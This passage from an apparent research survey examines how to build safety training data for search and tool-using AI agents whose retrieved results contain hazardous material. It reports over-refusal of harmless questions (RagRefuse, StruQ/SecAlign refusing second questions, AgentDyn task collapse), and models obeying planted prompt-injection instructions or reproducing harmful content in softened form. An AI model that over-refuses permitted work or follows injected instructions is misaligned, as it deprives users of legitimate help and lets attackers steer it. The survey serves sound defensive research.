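To test whether the long context mattered, the researchers made a short version of the data with the same questions and responses but no documents. They mixed each version with an equal amount of general long-context training data. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 43.2 to 50.4 with the short version and to 54.5 with the full one. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 51.4 to 59.1 with the short version and to 63.7 with the full one. More than 60% of the improvement therefore remained without the documents. For the partly harmful tasks, removing the documents also removed the harmful statement, leaving only a question about a missing text and a safe response.

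Huang and colleagues' results support the claim that general short safety data transfers poorly to long contexts, which is weaker than their conclusion that short safety data can't produce safety there. Two standard sets of short safety data changed the scores by only −0.6 to 3.2 points, but short examples taken from the right tasks produced most of the improvement. Including the documents helped further, and not only in long contexts. On a test of short requests disguised by attacks, the full version with documents raised Llama's score from 5.9 to 33.7, while the short version raised it only to 13.8.

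### How much of the text is hazardous, and where it stands

Huang and colleagues inserted statements at every depth, which kept position from becoming a cue. Another reason to vary position is that models notice harmful text better in some places than in others. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. (This is a different Fraser from the co-author of RAG-Safety-Bench.) They shuffled toxic, offensive or hateful sentences among harmless ones, numbered them all, and asked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Assembling the texts from separate sentences let them change one property at a time.

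When a quarter of a 1,500-token text was harmful, Llama-3 found the harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the text and least reliably in the last. When the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the model missed more of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. It still estimated the proportion of harmful text fairly well, but an answer that has to leave out one passage and use the rest depends on identifying which sentences are harmful.

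The models best balanced catching harmful sentences and sparing harmless ones when about 25% of the text was harmful. At 50%, they found a larger share of the harmful sentences but also flagged more harmless ones. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't establish the best mixture for training data. It also used abuse from social media, which is often recognisable from a single word, whereas weapon directions can be written in polite language.

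If the findings carry over, the hazard in the forum post is harder to catch because the post comes last and makes up a small part of the text. A training set in which hazardous passages fill most of the context would give the model practice on the easy cases. However, a model that overlooks the hazard in a mostly harmless context may also be less likely to use the hazardous passage in its answer. The models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested answered most harmless questions correctly from the relevant documents alone, but got only 20% to 33% right when the context also included distracting documents.

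### When harmless questions meet harmful documents

A larger share of harmful text causes the opposite problem, where models start to refuse questions they should answer. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a dataset for measuring this. It has 2,970 examples, 2,475 for development and 495 for testing. About half of the questions are harmless. Each question comes with three, five or seven passages in one of 15 arrangements of harmful (H) and benign (B) text, such as BBB, BBH, HBH or HHH, with 198 examples of each arrangement. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category.

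One example pairs a question about how clinicians evaluate chest pain with two useful passages and a third that offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. The harmful passages are answers from existing collections of harmful requests and answers, and a language model wrote the benign ones, so neither kind resembles a real web page. The cue described earlier is also present, because the two kinds come from different sources.

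The test asks how often a model refuses a harmless question, directly or indirectly. Llama-3.1-8B did so 53.4% of the time and Qwen1.5-7B only 4.7%. For Llama, three things mattered:

- **Share.** Bundles with only benign passages caused few problems. A mixed arrangement such as BHB doubled the rate of refusals, and the rate climbed steeply as harmful passages became more frequent.
- **Number.** Going from three to seven passages with the same kind of arrangement added roughly 20% to 25% more refusals.
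- **Domain.** The model refused most often in chemistry, then in medicine and law, and least often in cybersecurity and the general category. Qwen's few refusals were mostly about finance.

The effect of order is harder to judge. BBH and HBH differ in both the share of harmful passages and their order. Comparing HBH with HHB would isolate order, since each has two harmful passages, but Maskey and colleagues mostly describe the effect of the number of harmful passages.

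The prompt creates a more serious problem because it tells the model to use only the information in the passages. If all of them are harmful and the question is about something else, a model that obeys can't answer. Replacing only some of the benign passages with harmful ones also leaves less useful information. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model given a similar instruction and three true but off-topic passages abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages. Some of Llama's 53.4% may therefore be admissions that the answer wasn't there, if the model that judged the responses counted these as refusals. To separate the effect of harmful content from that of missing information, a builder could keep the same useful passages in every version of an example and add either a harmful passage or a harmless one of similar length.

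Maskey and colleagues then reduced the refusals without training the model. They recorded the model's internal activations at one of its middle layers while it wrote, and averaged them over each response. Let $A$ be the harmless questions that the model answered with clean passages, and $R$ the harmless questions that it refused with contaminated ones. If $h_i$ is the average activation for response $i$, the steering vector is

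$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_i .$$

For a new question, they add a multiple of it to the activation at every token the model writes:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v .$$

This cut Llama's rate of refusing harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3%, and Qwen's from 4.7% to zero. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the layer and the strength $\alpha$ on part of the test set, picking the values that gave the most direct answers. The percentages also don't match the reported test set of 263 harmless questions, since no whole number out of 263 gives 53.4%, 4.3% or 4.7%. All three fit 232, the number listed for harmful questions, so the paper may have swapped the two counts.

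The vector has a confound, because the two groups differ both in whether the model refused and in whether the passages were clean. Moving the activations towards $A$ could make the model less inclined to refuse, or it could make the model treat a contaminated context as clean. In the second case, the model might use the harmful passage freely, and the measure would not detect this because it counts any attempt at an answer as a success. Maskey and colleagues say that the model still refuses when it should, but their table of results covers only harmless questions.

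### Whether the passage bears on the question

Huang and colleagues distinguish inserted text that is relevant to the surrounding document from text that isn't. For search results, relevance to the question matters at least as much, and a passage can have one kind of relevance without the other. A hateful sentence inserted into an unrelated document is out of place there but highly relevant to a question about that sentence. The fake certificate in RagRefuse belongs to the same broad field as the question about chest pain but doesn't help answer it. The forum post shares a subject with the other four results, but the historian doesn't need it.

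If the hazardous passage in every example is off-topic, a model can handle all of them by ignoring irrelevant text, which a good search assistant should do anyway. It would not learn what to do when a hazardous passage contains part of the answer. For example, the forum post might also give the best account of why the depot's storage failed. A good response would use that account and leave out the weapon directions a paragraph later. A model can learn this only from examples with useful and hazardous text on the same page, and neither LongSafety nor RagRefuse seems to have been designed to teach it.

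There is a precedent for teaching a model to use one retrieved passage and disregard another, though it concerns false information. Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, built 1,653 examples, each with a question, a correct passage, a plausible but fictitious one, and an answer that GPT-4o wrote from the correct passage alone. The model sees both passages during training. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, and $d_c$ and $d_f$ the correct and fictitious passages, the aim is

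$$p_\theta(a \mid q, d_c, d_f) \;\approx\; p_\theta(a \mid q, d_c),$$

so that the fictitious passage makes no difference to the answer. The historian's case could use the same recipe. A builder would write the target response from the four harmless results and then put the forum post back into the context.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for one pass over the data, which took only 20 steps. Accuracy on the 165 test questions rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, reducing errors from 38 to 3, and helpfulness ratings did not fall. An answer counted as accurate if it contained nothing beyond the correct passage, even if it covered only part of the question. This measures leakage from the unwanted passage, and a safety test would need a very similar measure.

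The researchers also tried wrapping the passages in XML-style tags to mark their boundaries, which gave 96.97%. This differs from the plain-text result by only two answers out of 165, though they discuss at some length why plain text might work better.

The precedent's weakness is that it's unclear what the model learned to recognise. Every example has exactly one good passage and one bad one, and GPT-4o wrote all the bad ones. The test questions came from the same process, so a model that had learned to reject passages in GPT-4o's style would do well on them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both limits and included two more relevant passages per example so that others could build more varied contexts.

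A safety version would have these problems and one more. A model may be able to catch a false passage by comparing it with the true one or by checking names and dates against the question. The forum post doesn't contradict the other results and may be entirely accurate, so the model has to recognise it as dangerous without their help.

### A rule that fits every example

Variation within the context is not enough if the responses follow too simple a pattern across the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. In 500, the user makes a harmful request, the results include a hazardous passage and the target response is a refusal. In the other 500, the request is legitimate, the results are harmless and the target is a normal answer. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests, or to refuse whenever the results include a hazardous passage. Both rules fit all 1,000 examples, so the data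 doesn't favour either, and a model that learned the second would refuse the historian's request.

Now add 250 legitimate questions whose results include a hazardous passage, each with a useful answer that leaves the passage out. The first rule now fits only 1,000 of 1,250 examples, or 80%, while the second still fits all of them. The effect on the loss is easy to calculate if we look only at the choice between refusing and answering. A model that relied entirely on whether a hazardous passage was present would face 500 refusals and 250 answers that it couldn't tell apart. The best it could do is refuse with probability 2/3, at a total cost of

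$$-500 \ln \tfrac{2}{3} \;-\; 250 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \;\approx\; 477.$$

A model that also took the request into account could bring this loss close to zero, so training now pushes the model towards that better rule. With only 25 added examples, the loss would be about 101. Even a few exceptions therefore create some pressure, although a model could memorise 25 of them.

The enlarged set still has a gap, because the model can follow the second rule by deciding whether to refuse from the request alone, as it would without search. Only the wording of the 250 answers trains it to distinguish the hazardous passage from the others, so the passage's position and share matter again. If the passage always came last in those examples, the model could write every answer from the first four results.

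Models do learn shortcuts of this kind. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection by giving them two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, the original Llama-3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second 90% of the time and the first only 6%. With another defence, SecAlign, it refused the second 34% of the time, and a Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused it 89.6% of the time. In the attack examples, the unwanted instruction tends to come late in the prompt, and the models had apparently learned to reject whatever comes late.

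The models ignored the second exam question partly because training against injection teaches a model to disregard a second, unrelated instruction, and a second exam question looks very much like one. The question came from the user, but the models had seen too few harmless examples of that form to learn the difference.

Li and colleagues also tested words that are common in attacks, such as "override", in 113 harmless prompts. The fine-tuned models refused between 0% and 16% of these prompts, while the original models refused 3% and 7%. The paper also reports much larger increases for such words, of up to 49 points, but those came from separate filters that screen prompts before a model reads them.

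They suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, but didn't test this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides some evidence that it helps, for ordinary requests. The paper attributes over-refusal to harmless elements of harmful training prompts, which the model learns to associate with refusing. Its remedy is to extract those elements and build harmless examples around them. These examples gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness than harmless examples from Alpaca, the general dataset Fu and colleagues used, and fewer were needed.

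For search results, a matched harmless example would share as much as possible with the hazardous one. The same query might return a forum post of the same length, in the same position, that explains how to store the same material safely. Such examples would address the features that usually accompany hazardous text, whereas the 250 added questions address its presence.

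## How are whole tool-use sessions turned into training data?

An agent may search, open a page, read a file and send a message before it answers, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. Its final answer may look harmless even if the agent obeyed a planted instruction three steps earlier. Developers therefore often train agents for safety on whole sessions, or trajectories. They have created this data by adding a danger to a harmless session, starting from a harmful plan, comparing sessions from different models, and having a model repair its own failures. These datasets mostly cover prompt injection, harmful requests or careless actions, so they are relevant here mainly for their methods, which developers could adapt to hazardous passages.

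### Adding a danger to a harmless session

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, present a family of small models, of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, that read a trajectory and judge whether the agent behaved safely. They also use these judges to filter SFT data for other agents, which they make in four steps:

1. A data engine writes an ordinary session, in which a user asks for something and an agent calls tools to do it.
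2. The engine adds a risk to one part of the session: a tool's description, the user's request, a tool call or a tool's response.
3. A language model writes a safe continuation. It should refuse the unsafe request or planted instruction, and still finish the harmless part of the task where possible.
4. AgentDoG 1.5 examines the finished session, and the researchers keep it only if it passes.

The engine draws one source of risk, one failure mode and one kind of harm from a fixed taxonomy. A planner then writes an outline that specifies the tools, the order of the steps and the point at which the risk enters. The same outline can produce an unsafe session or a safe one, in which the agent refuses, checks, warns or takes a less risky action.

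This would suit the depot example well. A builder would replace one of five harmless results with the forum post and keep the original session as a closely matched harmless example.

Liu and colleagues generated 32,787 pairs of sessions with the engine, and 28,705 passed the filter. They added 50,000 ordinary sessions from three older tool-use collections as harmless examples, so safety sessions made up about 36% of the mixture. A session's origin could therefore indicate whether it calls for caution, as it could with generated pages.

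The filter checks whether the agent recognised the unsafe source, neutralised it, avoided unsafe tool calls and kept to the legitimate task. It also checks that the final response contains no harmful content, which is the most important check for a session with a hazardous passage. The filter's 4-billion-parameter judge correctly classified 72.4% of 1,000 test sessions built on the same taxonomy.

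### What the safety sessions changed

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3.5-4B: one on the ordinary sessions alone, one with unfiltered safety sessions added, and one with filtered safety sessions added. The table gives percentages, with each public test's name in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary only | With unfiltered safety data | With filtered safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
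| Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) | 28.4 | 27.8 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Harm score, lower is better (AgentHarm) | 57.5 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 20.3 |
| Safe behaviour (AgentSafetyBench) | 34.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Successful attacks (AgentSecurityBench) | 90.4 | 85.2 | 34.7 | 23.8 |
| Tasks done without attack (AgentDojo) | 77.2 | 36.1 | 38.5 | 42.5 |
| Tasks done without attack (AgentDyn) | 49.4 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
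| Correct function calls (BFCL) | 76.0 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 81.1 |

The safety sessions taught the model to refuse harmful requests and resist attacks, neither of which it learned from ordinary sessions. Liu and colleagues' figures show that the unfiltered sessions account for most of the improvement over the original model on refusals and attacks, although they call filtering the key factor. Ordinary data alone produced about four fifths of the gain on AgentSafetyBench. Filtering removed only one session in eight, yet it cut successful attacks by 11 points and raised refusals by 12.5, which suggests that a fairly small number of badly written sessions can make the model noticeably less safe.

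The safety sessions made the model much less useful. On AgentDyn, which simulates shopping, code repositories and daily errands, it went from completing about half of the tasks to completing one in sixteen, even without any attacks. These tasks often require consequential actions such as payments and account changes, and the safety sessions may have taught the model to avoid such actions altogether. Successful attacks on AgentDyn also fell, from 12.1% to 1.0%, but an agent that completes so few tasks is hard to hijack anyway. The function-calling test doesn't detect the loss of usefulness because it checks only whether a model picks the right function and fills in the arguments.

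Over-caution can't be the whole explanation, because training on the ordinary sessions alone, which were meant to preserve usefulness, halved the AgentDojo score. Perhaps training on the older collections replaced a newer model's habits with worse ones. A developer who adds harmless sessions to a safety dataset should at least test the effect of training on those sessions alone first.

Reinforcement learning after the SFT recovered some of the loss. Liu and colleagues wrote 15,222 tasks for small simulated environments and grouped them in threes: an ordinary task, the same kind of task with an instruction planted in a document or message, and a harmful request. Task completion rose from 6.1% to 22.8% on AgentDyn and from 42.5% to 53.0% on AgentDojo. The refusal rate rose slightly, to 77.3%, but the attack success rate on AgentSecurityBench went back up from 23.8% to 46.8%.

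The reward may be partly responsible. For tasks with a planted instruction, it combines a usefulness score $U$ and a safety score $S$ as

$$R = 0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U.$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that does the task and stays safe gets 1. An agent that does the task but obeys the planted instruction gets 0.5, and one that stays safe but does nothing gets 0.25. An agent that can't do both therefore scores higher by being useful and unsafe. That might be tolerable when the harm is a misplaced calendar entry, but with hazardous passages the same weights would favour an answer containing the weapon directions over a safe but unhelpful one.

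### Starting from a harmful plan

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the harm in the user's request. The researchers observed that harmful activities often follow similar patterns, and wrote these down as abstract chains of one to five actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. A language model proposed chains for 64 types of harm, using a list of 42 actions. The researchers then removed the implausible chains by hand, leaving 240.

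Each abstract action corresponds to several simulated tools. For example, a web search can use a simulated Google, Bing or Baidu. A chain of $N$ steps with $M$ tools for each step has $M^N$ versions, so three steps with three tools each give 27. For each sampled version, a model wrote a request that an agent could carry out with those tools.

The researchers wrote harmless requests from the same tool chains, so the sequence of tools doesn't reveal which requests are harmful. They also added borderline cases from security testing and medical research. One model checked that each request was as harmful or harmless as intended. Another model, Mistral Large, which rarely refuses such requests, tried to carry them out, and the researchers dropped any requests that lacked necessary details.

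The target responses differ sharply between the two kinds of request. For harmless ones, Mistral Large worked through a full session with the simulated tools. For harmful ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a refusal. Zhang and colleagues describe what the model should learn as a function

$$F : (x, T) \rightarrow \{\text{execute}, \text{refuse}\},$$

where $x$ is the request and $T$ the set of available tools. Tool outputs don't appear in it, because the model is supposed to decide before any tool has returned anything. Given the historian's question, a model trained this way should choose to execute, and the training offers no further guidance when the forum post arrives.

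The finished dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 multi-step sessions from existing collections. The researchers trained three models on it and tested them on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
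| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |

A prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests was far less effective, raising Qwen's refusal rate to 44.3% and Ministral's to only 0.6%.

Two of the three models scored higher on helpfulness after training, but one of them, Functionary, also refused 22 of the 176 harmless tasks, up from one before. Its overall score still rose because its score on the tasks it accepted went from 46.2% to 60.9%, presumably from practice on the harmless sessions. The refusals reduced its gain by about 7 points. The comparison also starts from models with plain prompts. When the researchers asked the original Qwen to reason before each action, it scored 69.3% on harmless tasks and refused none, so a better prompt helped more than the training on that measure.

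### Choosing between two sessions

Preference training needs a better and a worse session for the same task. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) collected such pairs with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model makes up the tools' responses. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed an amount and overwrote an existing order. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

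Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks, which produced 3,888 sessions. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, separately gave each session a safety score and a helpfulness score from 0 to 3. Plaut then formed every pair of sessions on the same task and kept those whose scores differed by at least 2.

Each task's 27 sessions can be paired in 351 ways, which gives 50,544 pairs across all the tasks. Depending on the judge, 11,073 or 13,380 pairs met the safety requirement, and 10,151 or 12,889 met the helpfulness requirement. Plaut also made a combined dataset by averaging the safety and helpfulness scores, but only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs qualified for it. Each run used half of the tasks for training pairs and the other half for testing, and the judge that had not scored the training data scored the test.

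The question was whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. Write $\text{Safety}(S)$ for the safety score after safety training, $\text{Safety}(H)$ after helpfulness training, and $\text{Safety}(S,H)$ after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Plaut defines persistence as

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

A value of 1 means the helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it left the model no safer than one trained for helpfulness alone. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the average was 0.84 at both training strengths that Plaut tried, and individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, helpfulness gains kept only 0.11 or 0.04 of their value.

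This looks more encouraging than the search experiments, in which training on harmless trivia made some agents less safe, but those experiments used different training methods and measured responses to harmful requests, while ToolEmu mostly measures carelessness with legitimate ones. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

None of the trained models became clearly both safer and more helpful. Changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a downward-sloping line ($R^2 = 0.77$), even for models trained on the combined scores. Plaut suggests a shortage of combined pairs as one possible reason. The selection rule may be another. Because it requires a gap of 2 between averages, the worse session in a combined pair can average at most 1. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a session that completes the task recklessly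 might score the reverse, so both average 1.5. Neither can be the worse half of a pair, so the combined data has no pairs that favor a careful, complete session over either one. Most of its pairs compare good sessions with sessions that were bad in both respects.

For hazardous passages, the most informative comparison would be between two equally useful answers, only one of which includes the passage. Selecting pairs with a large gap in safety scores and a small gap in helpfulness scores would keep these comparisons, while requiring a large gap in the average of the two scores would discard them.

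Whole sessions are also hard to compare precisely because two models given the same task may choose different tools at the first step and read different outputs from then on. Plaut masks those outputs, but the loss still covers every step the agent took, including many that were unrelated to the difference in safety. A builder could avoid this by running a single session until the agent receives the hazardous page, then branching there so that both continuations start from the same page.

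### Repairing the model's own failures

Sessions from 27 models contain many mistakes that the model in training would never make. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) uses only the model's own mistakes. Its method, FATE, first runs the model on a set of tasks and collects the sessions in which it fails. The same model then receives the task, its failed session and feedback on what went wrong, and writes eight corrected versions.

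Many of these repairs are poor. Some remain unsafe, some merely refuse and some contain invalid tool calls. The researchers therefore reset the environment, run each repair from the same starting point and score it from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of tools. They drop repairs that score too low on any of the last three. From the rest they keep those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other repair is at least as good on every score and better on one. To choose among the survivors, they calculate

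$$r = \sum_m w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m w_m (1 - z_m),$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, $w_m$ its weight, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty for the worst weighted shortfall. The selected repairs become targets for SFT. A round of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes eight new repairs per failure and learns to favour those with an above-average $r$. The whole cycle then starts again with the improved model's failures.

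The formulas set a minimum score for usefulness but none for security, which would matter for hazardous text. Suppose one repair ignores a planted instruction and does most of the task, while another does all of the task but also obeys the instruction. Neither beats the other on every score, so both can be on the front. The weights for such tasks clearly favour the safe repair, but if none of the eight repairs is safe, a useful and unsafe one can still become a training target. A dataset of hazardous passages would need a rule that rejects every repair containing the dangerous detail.

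Yin and colleagues ran two rounds of FATE on five models from different families and tested them on held-out tasks. For Qwen3-8B, training reduced the success rate of planted instructions on AgentDojo from 81.2% to 54.0%. The model still did what the user wanted in 39.2% of attacked tasks, up from 13.2%. On AgentHarm, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. The other four models improved by similar amounts.

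The abstract claims reductions of 33.5% in successful attacks and 82.6% in harmful compliance compared with strong baselines. Both figures match the comparison with the untrained model. The strongest rival on attacks was a filter that restricts which tools the agent may use, and it brought successful attacks down to 55.2% without any training, only 1.2 points above FATE. FATE's advantage over the filter lies more in usefulness, since the filtered agent completed only 31.2% of attacked tasks. More than half of the attacks also still worked. (The untrained Qwen3.5-4B of Liu and colleagues started at 10.5% on AgentDojo, so the two sets of results evidently come from very different test conditions.)

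Removing parts of the method shows which of them matter:

| Version of the method | Successful attacks | Attacked tasks completed | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |
| SFT only | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| No rescoring of repairs | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning for safety only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |

SFT on the repairs alone produced most of the improvement, but only when the researchers ran and rescored the repairs before using them. When they rewarded only safety, the agent resisted attacks about as well as it did with the full method but completed far fewer tasks. A dataset builder could probably get most of the improvement with checked repairs and ordinary SFT.

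Repairing failed sessions is attractive for hazardous passages because it produces a pair of responses for preference training. The failed session contains the worse response, an answer that passed on something dangerous, and the repair supplies the better one in the model's own words. Llama 2 did well when trained on refusals it had written itself, and the same might hold for answers that leave out a passage. Someone would have to mark the dangerous part of the page beforehand so that a checker could compare the answer with it.

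During training, the model has its failed session and the feedback in context when it writes the corrected session, but in use it has neither. The results on held-out tasks show that the skill carries over to first attempts to some degree. With hazardous passages, the failed session would also put a second copy of the dangerous text in the model's context, already rewritten as an answer. Correcting that answer is easier than spotting the danger in search results unaided.

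### How much of this is about hazardous knowledge

None of the four projects reports what share of its examples include a tool returning accurate, dangerous information that the user didn't ask for. Their designs suggest that the share is zero or close to it.

| Source | Where the danger comes from | Share with hazardous knowledge in tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Harmful requests, planted instructions, false information, malicious tools, the agent's own errors | Not reported, and the taxonomy has no such source |
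| Zhang and colleagues | The user's request | None by design |
| Plaut | Careless actions, mostly on legitimate requests | Not reported, and the safety score doesn't measure it |
| Yin and colleagues | Planted instructions and harmful requests | Not reported, and no task type covers it |

The taxonomy behind AgentDoG 1.5 comes closest. Its sources of risk include web pages with hidden instructions, unreliable information and manipulated tool feedback. These are all deceptive or wrong, and the forum post is neither. The taxonomy does list "instruction for harmful or illegal activity" as a way for an agent to fail, so the engine could describe the bad answer to the historian, but a builder would have to add a label for the page that led to it.

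ToolEmu's scoring has a different gap, because its safety rubric concerns the risks of the agent's tool calls. An agent that searched harmlessly and then recited the weapon directions in its final answer would have made no risky call, so it could receive full marks under the rubric's wording. Pairs chosen by that score would not train a model in how to handle the directions, or might even favour the session that repeated them.

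Developers of deployed agents disclose less about their training data. For Fara-1.5, a model that operates a computer for its user, instruction-following and safety data together made up about 0.1% of the training mixture, whereas safety sessions alone made up more than a third of Liu and colleagues' mixture. The Fara-1.5 figure doesn't show whether any of the safety data involved hazardous pages.

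Test results can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models on sessions in which a tool returns hazardous material. In the AgentHarm tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4% of harmful tasks, GPT-4o-mini 18.2% and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash 9.1%. On ToolEmu, Plaut's two judges gave GPT-5 safety scores of 2.62 and 2.28, while no open-weight model scored above 1.80 with the first judge or 1.42 with the second. The companies' models clearly differ in how cautious they are, and some of that difference probably comes from training on agent sessions. But a model can get these scores by refusing bad requests and checking before it acts, even if its training data included no example of a tool returning a weapon recipe to someone who asked about history.

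## What should the model be taught to answer?

A builder who has the historian's question, the search session and the forum post still has to write the answer the model will learn to give. It could be a refusal, an answer that leaves out the weapon directions without comment, one that mentions the omission, or a safe completion that discusses the dangerous subject only in general terms. None of the experiments below compares all four on the same hazardous search results, so the case for each rests partly on reasoning.

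### Four answers to the historian

| Target response | What the historian would read |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | The assistant can't help, because the results contain dangerous material |
| Silent omission | The cause of the explosion and the new storage rules, taken from the four harmless results |
| Disclosed omission | The same account, with a note that one result gave weapon directions and that the answer leaves them out for safety |
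| Safe completion | The same account, with a sentence explaining that people have misused the material as a weapon, but no quantities or steps |

A refusal is the easiest target to write and to check, and it works even if the model can't tell which part of the page is dangerous. But it teaches the model to abandon the task over one bad result, even when four good ones answer the question. Maskey and colleagues built RagRefuse to measure this problem. A training set whose only long documents were malicious made Llama 1 refuse most news articles. If the model is taught to refuse, anyone who can get a hazardous page to rank highly for a subject can also stop the assistant from answering questions about it.

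Silent omission gives the historian everything he asked for. The target contains no hazardous words and doesn't draw attention to the post. However, he can't tell that anything is missing, which matters if the post also had the best account of the storage failure, or if he asked for a summary of all five results. A developer reading the answer can't tell whether the model recognised the danger or just didn't need the fifth result.

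The model may not learn to recognise the danger. Suppose that half of the examples have the hazardous post as the fifth search result, the other half have a harmless post there, and no target uses either one. A model can then fit every example by always ignoring the fifth result. If the targets in the hazardous half include a note about the omission, a model that can't tell the posts apart has to guess whether the note will come. Its loss from guessing averages at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per example, and it can remove this loss only by learning what makes the post hazardous. A builder can also give the model a reason to tell the posts apart without a note, by making the harmless post useful so that the target draws on it.

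Telling the user that material was left out is also more honest, but the note can do harm. If it names the website or the method, a reader learns where to look and the model is trained to write those details. A short, fixed note that gives only the type of material left out would limit this. A model may also start adding notes to answers based on harmless results. Including matched harmless examples without a note would limit that.

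A general-level answer is most useful when the dangerous subject is part of the question, as when the historian asks why the new rules restrict who may buy the material. Training on such answers teaches the model to judge how much detail is safe, which is harder than deciding whether to use a passage. The builder has to make that judgment for every example, and a sentence that is vague to most readers may be a useful hint to a chemist. The model can also offer a milder version that is still harmful. Chu and colleagues found answers in which a model declined to translate a text, offered a more polite version and then reproduced the harm. In others, it declined to write a story from the text but offered a summary with the same content. They suspect that models answer this way because human raters preferred alternatives to plain refusals.

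### The same answers to a harmful question

If the user asks how to build the weapon, a refusal deprives no legitimate user of anything, and the remaining question is what else the response should include. Answering without using or mentioning the hazardous page is risky because the model can still supply the omitted steps from memory, as happened in several of the retrieval experiments. Telling the user that the page contains directions is worse, since it confirms to someone who wants them that a search will find them. A general answer may give an attacker a starting point, but it can also help a curious or distressed person more than a bare refusal would.

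Researchers disagree about whether the answer should keep an explicit refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, whereas other methods replace refusals with safe content. Keeping the refusal has a practical advantage for training data because a checker can confirm it is there, though the checker still has to read the rest of the answer.

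### Judging the answer instead of the request

The most detailed published argument for safe completions is OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). It describes two requests for the same details of a circuit that ignites fireworks material, both given to o3, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request opened by asking how to light the material from a distance. The wording determined whether the model refused, even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

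OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, in two stages. For the SFT stage, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the safety policy for its subject, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt, so that GPT-5 learns to apply it without seeing it. The targets take one of three forms:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
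- a safe completion, which gives general help without working instructions, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out
- a refusal with a short reason and alternatives, if the model can't safely meet any part of the request

The three forms don't separately address a harmless request with a hazardous source. The policy still applies to the historian's question, even though the question is harmless and would seem to call for a direct answer, because the policy concerns what the answer contains. OpenAI asks whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. Weapon directions do that whether the model remembers them or copies them from a forum.

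In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and another scores helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response with a severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns no reward, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with relevant alternatives, so the model can still earn a reward when it has to withhold what the user wants.

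The product is less strict with borderline answers. A fully safe answer with $h = 0.5$ scores 0.5, while a very helpful one that mildly breaks the policy, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$, scores 0.63. A builder who uses this reward for hazardous passages therefore has to score any working detail from the page close to zero. Both reward models also take only the prompt and the final response as input. For search data, they would need the tool output too, because without it they couldn't detect whether an answer had dropped useful material or whether a note about an omission was true.

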